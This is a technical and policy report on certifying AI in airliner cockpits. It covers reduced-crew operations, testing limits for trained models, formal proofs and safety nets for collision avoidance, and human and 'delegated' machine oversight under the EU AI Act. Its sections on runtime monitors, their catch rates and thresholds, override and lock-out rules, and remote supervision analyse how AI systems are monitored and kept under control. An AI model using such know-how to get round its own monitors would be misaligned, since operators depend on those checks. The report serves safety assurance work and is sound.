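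Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the crew would find out after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as colleagues took in the 1971 study. A cargo flight may also have no cabin crew.

**Fatigue and sleep inertia.** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair the resting pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes, so the proposed procedure keeps that pilot out of decisions until it has passed. Most participants in the failure experiments had trouble sticking to this waiting period, and several called it unrealistic, particularly when the captain is the one who has just woken.

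The experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how well crews handled an engine fire, but few pilots took part. The resting pilot was also already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the result doesn't cover the minutes in which a lone pilot would have to deal with a fire while waking a colleague.

Pilots flying alone in routine cruise rated their workload as comfortable and were bored. Workload could become high during a complex system failure, though this varied considerably between crews. Pilots who ended their colleague's rest period early, while a medical problem in the cabin was still developing, had an easier time than those who waited. The rule "wake your colleague when you need help" therefore depends on the pilot anticipating that need.

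Nearly all participants in the failure experiments worried about losing cross-checking. Rutten and colleagues expect software to check some predictable tasks, which leaves lone pilots to check their own work on the rest. Failures that trigger no alert are the hardest to catch, for example when someone transmits false GPS signals and the aircraft displays the wrong position.

**Physical needs and security.** The lone pilot has to stay strapped in the whole time the other pilot is resting. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, but the solo periods in the experiments lasted two and a half hours. In a security emergency, the resting pilot might not be able to get back to the flight deck.

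Sudden loss of cabin pressure threatens both pilots at once. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the resting pilot has to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this is feasible.

### What EASA has done since

EASA had moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 before the study ended, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study, the agency said its rulemaking would concentrate on "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots. It may reconsider smaller crews once this technology has proved its safety benefit in normal service.

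The rulemaking task originally aimed to create a framework for eMCO. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) now describes it as a task on smart cockpits and lists it as on hold. The plan lists the research project as completed. A decision in 2030 therefore looks optimistic, although AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* noted in 2025 that manufacturers were already working on the technology EASA considers missing.

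### Each is the other's safeguard

If an AI system replaces the second pilot, a drowsy pilot makes more mistakes for the AI to catch and also catches fewer of the AI's. An applicant might argue that the AI co-pilot is safe because the pilot will catch its errors, and that a lone pilot is safe because the AI will catch theirs. Both claims could be true in a trial with a rested pilot and a working system, but both depend on the pilot's condition.

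If an alert pilot misses 10% of the AI's dangerous errors, and a drowsy one misses all of them, being drowsy for a tenth of the cruise raises the share that gets through from 10% to 19%:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

These figures are invented. They also understate the problem, because they leave out the pilot's own additional mistakes.

Two human pilots also check each other, but the case for their safety isn't circular, because an airline doesn't rely on the captain's checks to show that the first officer can fly. Each has qualified separately, and two-pilot crews have decades of accident records behind them. An applicant seeking approval for an AI co-pilot could avoid a circular argument in the same way, with evidence of how the AI performs when the pilot does nothing and separate evidence of how the pilot performs when the AI is wrong. The applicant would also have to show that the two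 don't fail together. If both take the aircraft's position from the same false GPS signal, their agreement doesn't show that the position is correct.

Mutual checking also needs a rule for resolving disagreements between the pilot and the system. A confused pilot who can always override the system can overrule it when it is right, but if the system can lock the pilot out, a false alarm can lock out a healthy pilot. If, for example, sudden incapacitation occurs once in a million flight hours and the detector raises a false alarm once in 100,000, the system would lock out ten healthy pilots for every incapacitated one.

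Rutten and colleagues say that an incapacitated pilot must not be able to interfere with the controls. The same issue arises when a pilot intends to cause harm. In March 2015, the first officer of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A system that could have prevented this would need to be able to override a pilot's commands, but EASA defines Level 2 by the pilot's ability to intervene in everything the system does.

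### When the pilot is incapacitated

If the pilot flying alone collapses during an eMCO rest period, no pilot is controlling the aircraft until the other one takes over. Rutten and colleagues require the automatic flight system to keep the aircraft safe until then. Even if the collapse takes only 90 seconds to detect, the other pilot still has to wake up, reach the cockpit and work out what is happening. Including the full recovery period, the aircraft could have no pilot in control for more than half an hour.

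A system that was sharing the work at Level 2B then has to operate at Level 3. During eMCO, its role is close to Level 3A, with the sleeping pilot responding to the alert. In single-pilot operations there is no sleeping pilot, so the system has to reach an airport and land, perhaps with help from the ground. Emergency automatic landing systems already do this on some small aircraft.

In quiet cruise, a conventional autopilot could probably hold the aircraft steady for half an hour. The manufacturers are also expected to include automatic emergency descents and collision avoidance. A second problem during that half hour would be harder to handle. If Proxima's pilot collapsed on the approach to Frankfurt, for example, the autopilot would already have failed, so Proxima would have to fly the aircraft itself.

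Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation at around 10⁻⁶ for pilots aged 55 to 65, but don't state a unit. If this means per flight hour, two such pilots would both be incapacitated in the same hour about once in 10¹² hours, provided the causes were unrelated. When only one pilot is awake, meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures requires that detection, automatic flight and the handover to the other pilot together fail no more than once in 1,000 incapacitations. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Partial incapacitation is much more common and harder to detect.

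An assurance argument for an AI co-pilot should therefore cover Level 3 from the start, even if the system spends nearly all its time at Level 2B. EASA's guidance can be read either way on this. It classifies a system by its highest capability, which supports including Level 3. But the system in Boeing's taxi project is classified as Level 2A even though it reads back clearances without the pilot's approval, a Level 2B feature. The justification is that a few features of a higher level shouldn't raise the whole classification. That seems reasonable for a radio readback that the crew can correct. Applied to a co-pilot, the same reasoning would leave out Level 3, the one situation in which nobody else can fly the aircraft.

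### What manufacturers and pilots argue

Airbus and Dassault Aviation both asked EASA to allow flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise, according to AviTrader's *Single-pilot commercial flights on hold until at least 2030*. Their best argument is that automation already does most of the work in cruise, and airlines already leave one pilot alone at the controls during controlled rest. They can also argue that these extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would give tired pilots a proper chance to sleep.

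Fatigue is a problem with the current system. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 77% of pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit within four weeks. The survey covered about 7,200 pilots (Daleo, 2026, *Survey*). The association campaigns against reduced crews, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but even half the reported rate would mean that the second pilot is a less dependable check than the rules assume.

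The pilots reply that a microsleep matters far more when nobody is in the other seat. A pilot sleeping in controlled rest is also still in the cockpit and wakes within 45 minutes. Rutten and colleagues couldn't tell whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested overall. They also expect little economic benefit unless regulators extend the limits on pilots' duty hours, and longer duty would offset some of the extra rest.

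The pilots' associations make a strong argument that a second pilot can respond to problems nobody anticipated. A designer can automate checks that someone has thought of, but the colleague who questioned the diversion airport didn't need a list of checks to do so. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) went further in a paper for the UN's aviation organisation, arguing that automation cannot compensate for the missing pilot without compromising safety. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) raises medical objections. Simons also worked on EASA's study, so the paper and the study aren't fully independent.

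The manufacturers can answer that "cannot" overstates the study, which found only that nobody can show equivalent safety at present. The associations themselves called it "not a final verdict" in a statement published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. A second pilot also doesn't always help, since Air France 447 crashed with two pilots at the controls. Both sides have money at stake, because airlines would save on pilots and the unions represent those pilots.

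The unions opposed to removing the second pilot are currently prevailing. ALPA's *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) recalls talk of an A350 with a reduced crew by 2026 and says this push has stalled. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign, adding cabin crew, controllers and engineers. The ITF accepts AI that supports a two-pilot crew, and EASA also wants to see this use first.

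A recent American decision suggests that relying on operating conditions is risky. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the exemption was 40 years old and covered roughly 1,250 aircraft. The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) cites fatal accidents and widespread violations of the operating conditions. These jets had no AI co-pilot, and airlines supervise their pilots more closely than many private operators do. But eMCO would also depend on conditions, such as the waiting period after sleep that pilots found hard to follow in a simulator.

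EASA's planned trials of smart cockpits with two pilots could produce the evidence that both sides lack. An airline could record each mistake that the second pilot corrected and check whether the assistant had already flagged it. If second pilots corrected 1,000 mistakes in a year and the assistant had flagged 900, a lone pilot relying on the assistant would have received no warning about the other 100. The trials would still miss mistakes that pilots make only when alone, so finding those would require simulator tests with one pilot.

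## What evidence can stand in for a person checking each output?

When fewer people watch an AI system in flight, the safety argument has to rely more on evidence that engineers collect before the system enters service. They can test the system, control how they develop it, prove some of its properties mathematically, or add a simpler device that takes over when it goes wrong. European regulators don't yet accept any combination of these for a trained model in the most critical airborne functions.

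### How much testing would be enough?

If a system fails at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). Engineers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r* have to keep testing until a system that bad would have had only a 5% chance of getting this far:

e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, which gives *t* ≈ 3/*r*

| Highest acceptable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop |
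|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

A single failure increases the hours required by more than half, and the count restarts from zero for each new version of the model.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this problem for flight software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two shortcuts. The first extrapolates from how quickly the failure rate falls as testers find and fix faults, but this also takes far too long at such low rates. The second runs several separately written programs and multiplies their failure rates, which works only if the programs fail independently. Experiments had already shown that they often don't.

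Simulation can accumulate test hours much faster than real flying. Ten thousand computers running in real time would get through 30 million hours in about four months. But the simulated world may not resemble the real one closely enough. If the simulator draws every wet runway with the same kind of reflection, a landing aid could handle a million simulated wet runways and still fail on a real one.

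### Learning assurance for a landing aid

Since testing can't cover everything, EASA also wants evidence about how developers built the model. Its first guidance for machine learning, described in Aviation Today (2021), covered only Level 1. Issue 02 extended it to Level 2.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first half covers data and training, and the second covers turning the trained model into software that runs on the aircraft. Suppose a developer follows this process for a model that finds the runway in a camera image and reports how far the aircraft is to one side.

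The developer first declares the conditions in which the model has to work, called its operational design domain. These might include daylight and dusk, visibility of at least 1,500 metres, and paved runways 30 to 60 metres wide. According to mefby, EASA's newest draft treats this declaration as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can at least check whether an output occurred inside the declared conditions, even though nobody can trace it to a requirement.

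Writing a complete declaration is hard. Eight conditions with five possible values each already make 390,625 combinations, some of them impossible, and the developer may not think of a ninth condition, such as a freshly ploughed strip of snow beside the runway. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the domain from recorded data. Each record *i* gets a score *α*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for how close a new situation is to it, and the scores combine as

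*α* = 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…(1 − *α*ₙ)

A situation counts as inside the domain if *α* reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a situation that scores 0.6 against each of two records, and close to zero against the rest, is inside, because 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If it scored 0.6 against only one record, it would be outside. This method avoids relying on an expert's imagination, but the records contain only what somebody chose to measure. If nobody recorded whether there was snow beside the runway, two very different scenes can get the same *α*.

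The developer next specifies how many images to collect in each condition and how accurately to label them. The data set should be complete, with examples from every part of the domain, and representative, with conditions in the proportions that aircraft meet in operation. These aims conflict. If one approach in 10,000 has a low sun shining on a wet runway, a representative set of 100,000 approaches contains about ten of them. A model that handles all ten correctly could still fail on up to a quarter of such approaches, at 95% confidence. The developer therefore needs extra examples of rare conditions, and must correct for them when estimating the overall error rate.

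Test images also have to be properly separate from training images. A camera records many nearly identical frames during one approach, so a developer who splits the frames at random between the two sets will test the model on scenes almost identical to those it was trained on. Testing on airports that are left out of the training set entirely is a much better check.

During training, the developer records the settings and versions so that someone else can repeat the work. These records don't explain why the model gives a particular answer. A fully documented model could still have learned to rely on the white stripes at the start of the runway, and would then fail when snow covers them.

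The developer then measures generalisation, meaning how well the model does on data it hasn't seen. If it makes no errors on 30,000 new approaches, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 similar approaches. With flights averaging two hours, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour from the earlier landing example allows one failure in five million landings, which is 500 times stricter than the rate established by this test.

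Statistical learning theory could, in theory, supply the rest by giving an upper limit on a model's error rate from its complexity and the amount of training data. For a large network, though, the limit may be as unhelpful as "below 100%". Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that Issue 02 acknowledges these limits are usually too loose. They add that the draft of Issue 03 splits the objective into one part for limits that developers work out in advance and another for what developers find by checking the finished model.

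To test robustness, the developer checks that small changes to the input, such as a slightly darker image or a little sensor noise, don't produce a large change in the output. A model can pass this check and still fail when the input changes a lot, such as when a raindrop covers half the lens.

After that, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, often by storing its numbers less precisely. They have to test the converted version too, because a small shift in its output can matter. If a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 2,000 pixels, an error of three pixels moves the runway's estimated position by almost five metres at a distance of three kilometres.

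Monitoring continues in service because conditions can change. For example, an airport might replace its runway lamps with LEDs that look different to the camera. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect such drift in the data, along with misuse and declining performance. The airline would need a separate record of where the runway really was, because it can't identify the model's errors from a log of the model's answers alone. Monitoring also provides no evidence about the first flights, when there is no service experience yet.

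EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, worked on three of the hardest parts of this process, namely the completeness and representativeness of data, generalisation, and robustness. The researchers tested methods on software that transcribes air traffic control radio, on visual inspection of aircraft, and on collision avoidance. Christensen and colleagues describe how MLEAP defined the operational design domain for collision avoidance by the model's numerical inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Other researchers had included the weather and the pilot's reaction time. A computer can check MLEAP's definition in flight, but a case where the pilot reacts too slowly to a correct instruction would still be inside the domain, so an applicant would have to cover it elsewhere in the safety argument.

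### Proofs about a neural network

Collision avoidance has also been the main test case for mathematical proofs about neural networks. ACAS Xu tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn away from another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored the results in tables. Even after heavy reduction, the tables for horizontal turns needed more than 2 GB, while a typical flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. In 2016, researchers proposed training small neural networks to reproduce the tables.

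Compressing a table into a neural network this way introduces errors, and an error could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first solver of its type built to verify such networks. They checked ten properties, including that the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards you.

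The method works because of the simple units inside these networks. Each unit outputs max(0, *x*): it passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a network with a single unit compares two pieces of advice by computing

*D* = 2 × max(0, *x* − 0.4) − 0.5

where *x* is the distance to the other aircraft in miles, and a positive *D* means "clear of conflict". Does it ever give that advice within half a mile? If *x* is at most 0.4, the unit outputs zero and *D* is −0.5. If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.5, *D* is 2*x* − 1.3, which is never more than −0.3. Two short cases have covered every possible distance, including all those that a tester would never try.

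Each ACAS Xu network had 300 such units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoided checking most of them individually by ruling out whole groups at once. Some proofs still took hours or days, and the solver ran out of time on a few questions. On others, it found inputs for which a network broke the property, which was also useful because engineers can examine a specific failure.

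Much faster methods developed since then calculate limits on the output for a whole region of inputs and split it into cases only where those limits are too loose. The best tools now settle most of the original ACAS Xu questions in seconds. They can also handle much larger networks, though usually only for small changes around one particular image. A 2023 comparison on collision avoidance found that no tool both answered every question and scaled to large problems. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the proofs as covering selected properties, which leaves most of a network's behaviour unproven. For example, a network that turns the aircraft the wrong way could still satisfy the rule about "clear of conflict".

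A more basic problem with the landing aid is that nobody can write a formula that specifies exactly which images contain a runway, whereas the ACAS Xu property involves only a few distances, angles and speeds. Engineers can prove that making the pixels of one image up to 1% brighter or darker won't move the reported position of the runway by more than a metre. To prove that the reported runway is a runway, they would first need to define a runway in terms of pixels. AI agents that write proofs about software don't remove this obstacle, since they also need a specification.

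### Safety nets: store every mistake

In collision avoidance, a safety net makes it possible to get the right answer without trusting the network at all. Engineers run the network on every situation in the original table and list those where its answer differs from the table's. In flight, the computer uses the table's answer for any situation on the list and the network's answer for the rest.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X family, one for horizontal turns and one for climbs and descents. They trained and tested the networks on the same complete tables, which is acceptable here because there are no unseen cases. In most machine learning it would be a serious mistake. The last row of the table below gives a separate calculation for a plain table that stores only the best advice for each situation.

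| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the list of exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size of the safety net | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain table, one byte per situation | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

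Both safety nets fit in a current flight computer. On a workstation, they produce an output in under a tenth of a millisecond, and the system needs one per second. Their design guarantees that they match the original table in every listed situation. A worse network would only make the list longer, so nobody has to argue that the network generalises well.

The memory savings are less impressive than they look, because Christensen and colleagues' systems are much simpler than ACAS X. The horizontal one, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Compared with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, they report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical system. A plain table of the best advice would give the same answers in less memory, with no neural network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that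 storing the vertical list more efficiently would shrink that safety net to about 20 MiB, less than the plain table would need.

The case for safety nets therefore depends on larger systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each network in the full ACAS Xu would have to learn about 1.2 billion situations, compared with about 54,000 in their horizontal version. They warn against treating the sizes they report as an estimate for the real system. Nobody has yet shown what share of those 1.2 billion situations a small network would get right.

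The guarantee also covers only the points in the table. Real aircraft are usually between points, so the computer rounds to the nearest one. The horizontal table has a point every nine degrees, and rounding the direction of an aircraft 21,000 feet away can misplace it by about 1,650 feet. A 2021 version by Mathieu Damour and colleagues avoided this by dividing the situations into 304,000 boxes and trying to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each one. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net. This guarantee is stronger, but they gave it only for fixed speeds and for the moment when the two aircraft are closest.

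"100% correct" means that the output matches the table exactly, but the table could itself be wrong or rest on a bad assumption. Christensen and colleagues assume that the two aircraft don't coordinate their manoeuvres, although today's systems do. They also expect a pilot to judge whether the advice is safe before following it, so a person still checks the output in their design.

A safety net needs the right answer to every possible input in advance, so it can't help the landing aid. An image with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey has 256 to the power of a million possible versions, which is too many to work out in advance.

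### A simple monitor and a simple backup

Developers can instead accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and use a runtime monitor to limit the consequences. The monitor is a separate function that checks the AI in operation and hands control to a simpler backup when a limit is crossed. For the landing aid, the monitor could compare the camera's estimate of the aircraft's sideways position with one from another source, such as the runway's radio beam, and trigger an automatic go-around if the two differ by too much.

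The switching rule has to leave the backup enough time to work. Suppose the aircraft descends at 700 feet a minute, the monitor takes one second to react, and the aircraft sinks another 40 feet before it starts to climb. The monitor then has to act above roughly 52 feet. The full rule might be:

go around if the two estimates differ by more than *T* metres and the height is above 52 feet

The main attraction of the design is that engineers can write the monitor in conventional code, trace it to requirements and develop it to a high assurance level. If the monitor and the backup work, a wrong output from the camera leads to a go-around instead of a landing off the pavement. Because two independent components would have to fail, engineers could develop the monitor to level B and the model to a lower level.

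Choosing *T* means trading missed errors against needless takeovers. Suppose the two estimates normally differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of two metres, and a dangerous error shifts the camera's estimate by ten metres. If these differences follow a bell curve and the monitor makes one comparison per approach, the results are:

| Threshold *T* | Needless go-arounds | Dangerous errors missed |
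|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 1 in 22 approaches | 0.1% |
| 6 metres | 1 in 370 approaches | 2.3% |
| 8 metres | 1 in 16,000 approaches | 16% |

A monitor that misses only 1% of errors, as in the earlier Level 3B example, would need a threshold of about 5.35 metres and would trigger a needless go-around on about one approach in 130. Go-arounds are routine, but they bring an aircraft back into busy airspace with less fuel, so an airline wouldn't want several extra every day. Crews might also start switching the monitor off.

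A more accurate second source reduces both needless go-arounds and missed errors. If the standard deviation were one metre and the threshold five metres, each would be rarer than one in a million. Real measurements have more extreme errors than a bell curve predicts, so an applicant couldn't rely on numbers that small. An aircraft with such a good second source may also not need the camera. A landing aid is most valuable at airports without a radio beam, where the monitor would have the least to compare it with.

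Monitors work best when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A simple program can check that a route stays above the terrain even if it couldn't have planned the route. Recognising that an image doesn't contain a runway is about as hard as finding the runway, and a developer who trains a second network to do it must assure that network too. Christensen, Köster and colleagues leave trained detectors out of their method because each would need its own operational design domain.

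### Can a good process justify confidence in behaviour?

Much of the evidence in learning assurance concerns what developers did. People have long disputed whether such evidence can support a claim about how rarely a system will fail, and trained models have sharpened the dispute.

Defenders of process evidence can point to conventional software. Nobody has tested a flight control program for three billion hours, yet authorities approve such programs based on how they were developed. Investigators have seldom, if ever, traced a fatal airliner accident to code that departed from its requirements. Even in the 737 MAX crashes, the MCAS software did what Boeing had specified. Careful development also removes errors that no practical amount of testing would find.

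Critics answer that nobody has established how much a given process lowers the failure rate. For conventional software, the process at least produces a program that a competent reader can check. With a trained model, developers can do every step properly and get different behaviour each time. Christensen and colleagues trained each of their network designs five times with the same data and settings. The share of situations the networks got wrong varied between runs, and varied a lot for larger networks, even though the development records for a good run and a bad run would be almost identical.

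EASA's process partly answers this because it requires tests of the particular model that will fly, so the developer in this example would discard the bad runs. But the 3/*r* rule applies to those tests too. They can plausibly support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which takes 300,000 hours. Rates of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ would take 100 or 10,000 times as long, and the critics' objection is hardest to answer here because the process has to make up that shortfall.

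Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to combine the two kinds of evidence in 2012. It applies to a system with a complex component, which engineers test, and a component so simple that it might contain no faults at all. For the landing aid with its monitor, their result would be roughly:

chance of a dangerous failure on one approach ≤ chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the monitor has any fault

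If tests show that the AI is wrong on at most one approach in 10,000, and experts put the chance of a fault in the monitor at one in 1,000, then the chance that both fail is at most 10⁻⁷ per approach. This calculation doesn't assume that the two fail on different approaches, because a monitor without faults never fails. Process evidence seems much more convincing when it is used to show that the monitor has no faults, since careful development and proof can show this for a short program.

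The figure of one in 1,000 is the weak point, because it is still a judgement. The argument also needs a monitor that could in principle be perfect. A monitor that compares two noisy estimates doesn't meet that condition, because it will miss some errors even if its code is flawless.

### What authorities accept so far

EASA limits trained models to level C and bans lowering levels, but intends to review both rules once it has more experience. The target at level C is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is roughly where direct testing stops being practical, whether or not that is why EASA chose this limit. Researchers have also shown that conventional assurance can be extended to level C for a few trained models, including one that recognises runway signs.

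The ban on reductions also appears to remove the main regulatory benefit of a runtime monitor. A developer could build an excellent level B monitor for the landing aid, but couldn't use it to lower the model from level B to level C. The model would therefore remain ineligible, even though the monitor would make the aircraft safer.

The draft of Issue 03 may open another route through a "net safety benefit" credit, according to mefby. An applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the assurance level lowered by one, if a dedicated EASA board agrees. The credit wouldn't apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no level could fall below a set minimum. The credit could make the landing aid eligible if the final version keeps the ceiling at level C and allows the credit to count towards it.

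A good argument for such a credit is that certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails, so a system that prevents many accidents and causes a few gets no credit for the ones it prevents. Suppose that in ten million landings without the aid, five aircraft would touch down partly off the runway. If the aid prevents four of these and causes one, the total falls from five to two, so refusing to approve it would lead to more deaths.

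But an applicant needs the same evidence about rare errors that was missing before to know that the aid causes only one. If it actually causes six, the total rises to seven. A lower assurance level would require less evidence, even though the estimate of the benefit depends on that evidence. The benefit is easier to demonstrate for a system that only adds a warning and changes nothing else, provided pilots don't start relying on the warning.

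The same draft allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without controlling anything. These could provide the realistic hours that simulators lack. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect 300,000 hours in about ten weeks, but would need 20 years to reach 30 million.

The joint industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 would give developers an agreed process for trained models, as DO-178C does for conventional software. ELISA (2026) listed it for publication at the end of 2026. The committee drafting it, from the European body EUROCAE and the American SAE, published a statement of concerns about AI in aviation in 2021. In EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), members from EASA, Airbus and the engineering firm KBR explain how the draft corresponds to EASA's concept paper. Researchers have mapped a complete certification argument for a safety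 net to the draft, using ACAS Xu as the example. A published standard would make such arguments easier to compare, but a level B landing aid would still exceed EASA's limit even if its developer followed the standard fully.

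## What human oversight remains when nobody watches in real time?

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft lands itself every night with nobody watching. People still decide which airports it may use and in what weather. They can read its records in the morning, and they can ground every aircraft of its type.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described this kind of work as supervisory control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on his account to explain that the more automated a process is, the less a supervisor can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it. The supervisor's work therefore moves to the time before and after the machine acts.

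### Before, during and after the flight

The table assumes that the cargo aircraft uses a landing aid that sometimes misplaces the runway.

| Form of oversight | What people can do about the error | Condition of meaningful oversight that is hardest to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Keep the aid away from airports and weather where it is likely to fail | Information, since the aid has no service record yet |
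| Approving the design | Refuse approval or demand more tests | A known catch rate, since nobody counts the faults that reviewers miss |
| Responding to an alert in flight | Order a go-around | Time, and information if no alert comes |
| Reviewing fleet data | Spot a pattern, then correct or restrict the aid | Time, since the error has already happened |
| Grounding the fleet | Stop every aircraft from using the aid | Time, since managers may wait until they are certain |

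Setting limits and approving the design happen before the AI is in use, so strictly speaking they prepare for human oversight rather than provide it. Reviewing fleet data comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Analysts can spend a day on one landing and compare the aid's output with a separate record of where the runway was. A manager can also plant fake errors in the data and count how many the analysts find. But the review protects only flights that come after the one on which the error occurred.

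The protection depends on the size of the fleet and how fast people react. Suppose 500 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, and the aid causes one accident every 100,000 hours, when its makers believed it would cause one every ten million. The fleet flies about 4,100 hours a day, so the first accident would come after about 24 days on average. With ten aircraft, it would take more than three years on average, and the operator might wrongly conclude in the meantime that the aid was safe.

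Harmless errors can give an earlier warning. If the aid makes 20 of them for every accident, the first would appear after little more than a day, with only a one in 21 chance of an accident before it. But if analysts then took a month to investigate, the fleet would fly another 125,000 hours and have 1.25 accidents on average.

The 737 MAX crashes show that regulators can have the information and authority to act and still act too late. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second aircraft crashed 132 days after the first. An authority overseeing a pilotless fleet would have no pilots to remind, so it would have to restrict or ground the aircraft while a fix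 was developed.

Fleet oversight can also work quickly. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in cruise, injuring passengers. Airbus linked the event to solar radiation corrupting data in a flight-control computer and said about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix. EASA ordered the work on 28 November. The crew had regained control and reported what happened. On a pilotless aircraft, machines or someone on the ground would have to do both.

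### Remote and delegated oversight

According to mefby, EASA's draft of Issue 03 adds two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system sends an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. The two forms seem to correspond to Levels 3A and 3B.

The Level 3A landing aid, with its operator on call, is an example of remote oversight. Under delegated oversight, a second system would check the approach and order the go-around itself. This resembles runtime monitoring, but a system that fully emulated a pilot would also have to notice smoke, a truck on the runway, or a controller who sounds confused. If it needs a trained model to do this, that model needs assurance too.

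A machine overseer reacts in a fraction of a second, but its bigger advantage is that engineers can measure its catch rate. They can test it on 100,000 planted errors overnight, whereas a pilot would become suspicious, tired or bored. However, the measured rate covers only errors that somebody thought to plant and that the simulator reproduces realistically.

### Can a machine satisfy a law about human oversight?

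mefby writes that EASA designed both forms to meet Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which says that "natural persons" must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. For remote oversight this is plausible, at least for errors that trigger an alert. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the text.

The plainest objection is that an oversight system isn't a natural person. The abilities Article 14 lists, such as staying aware of one's own tendency to trust the AI too much, also make little sense for a machine. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, technology may support the people who oversee an AI system but not replace them.

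Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output. This rule concerns classification, not Article 14, but it would be odd for the Commission to accept having no person at all under Article 14 when it rejects a powerless one for classification.

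There are also arguments for EASA's position. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and lets a provider build some of them into the system. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, read the Act as allowing fully automated operation, provided people can oversee how the system functions and deal with its effects over its lifetime. Their list of measures includes built-in limits that the system can't override. Under this reading, people oversee the AI by choosing the limits, checking the records and suspending the system when necessary, and the oversight system carries out their decisions during the flight.

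The law is also meant to protect people. If an oversight system catches 99% of dangerous errors and a remote operator catches half, insisting on the operator would make people less safe. EASA only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so it has some room to adapt them.

Delegated oversight seems defensible only if named people keep real powers over the fleet. For example, a duty manager might receive a report of every intervention by the oversight system within an hour and have the authority to suspend the aircraft without asking the sales department. Under this arrangement, nobody could stop a bad landing already in progress, so the applicant would be asking EASA to accept that "in use" refers to the system's years in service rather than to each flight. That interpretation is strained, and no court has settled the question.

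### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

Remote oversight saves money mainly if one person can supervise several aircraft. ASTM, a standards organisation, sees potential for one person to do this safely as automation improves. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added the term "multiple simultaneous operations" to its drone guidance.

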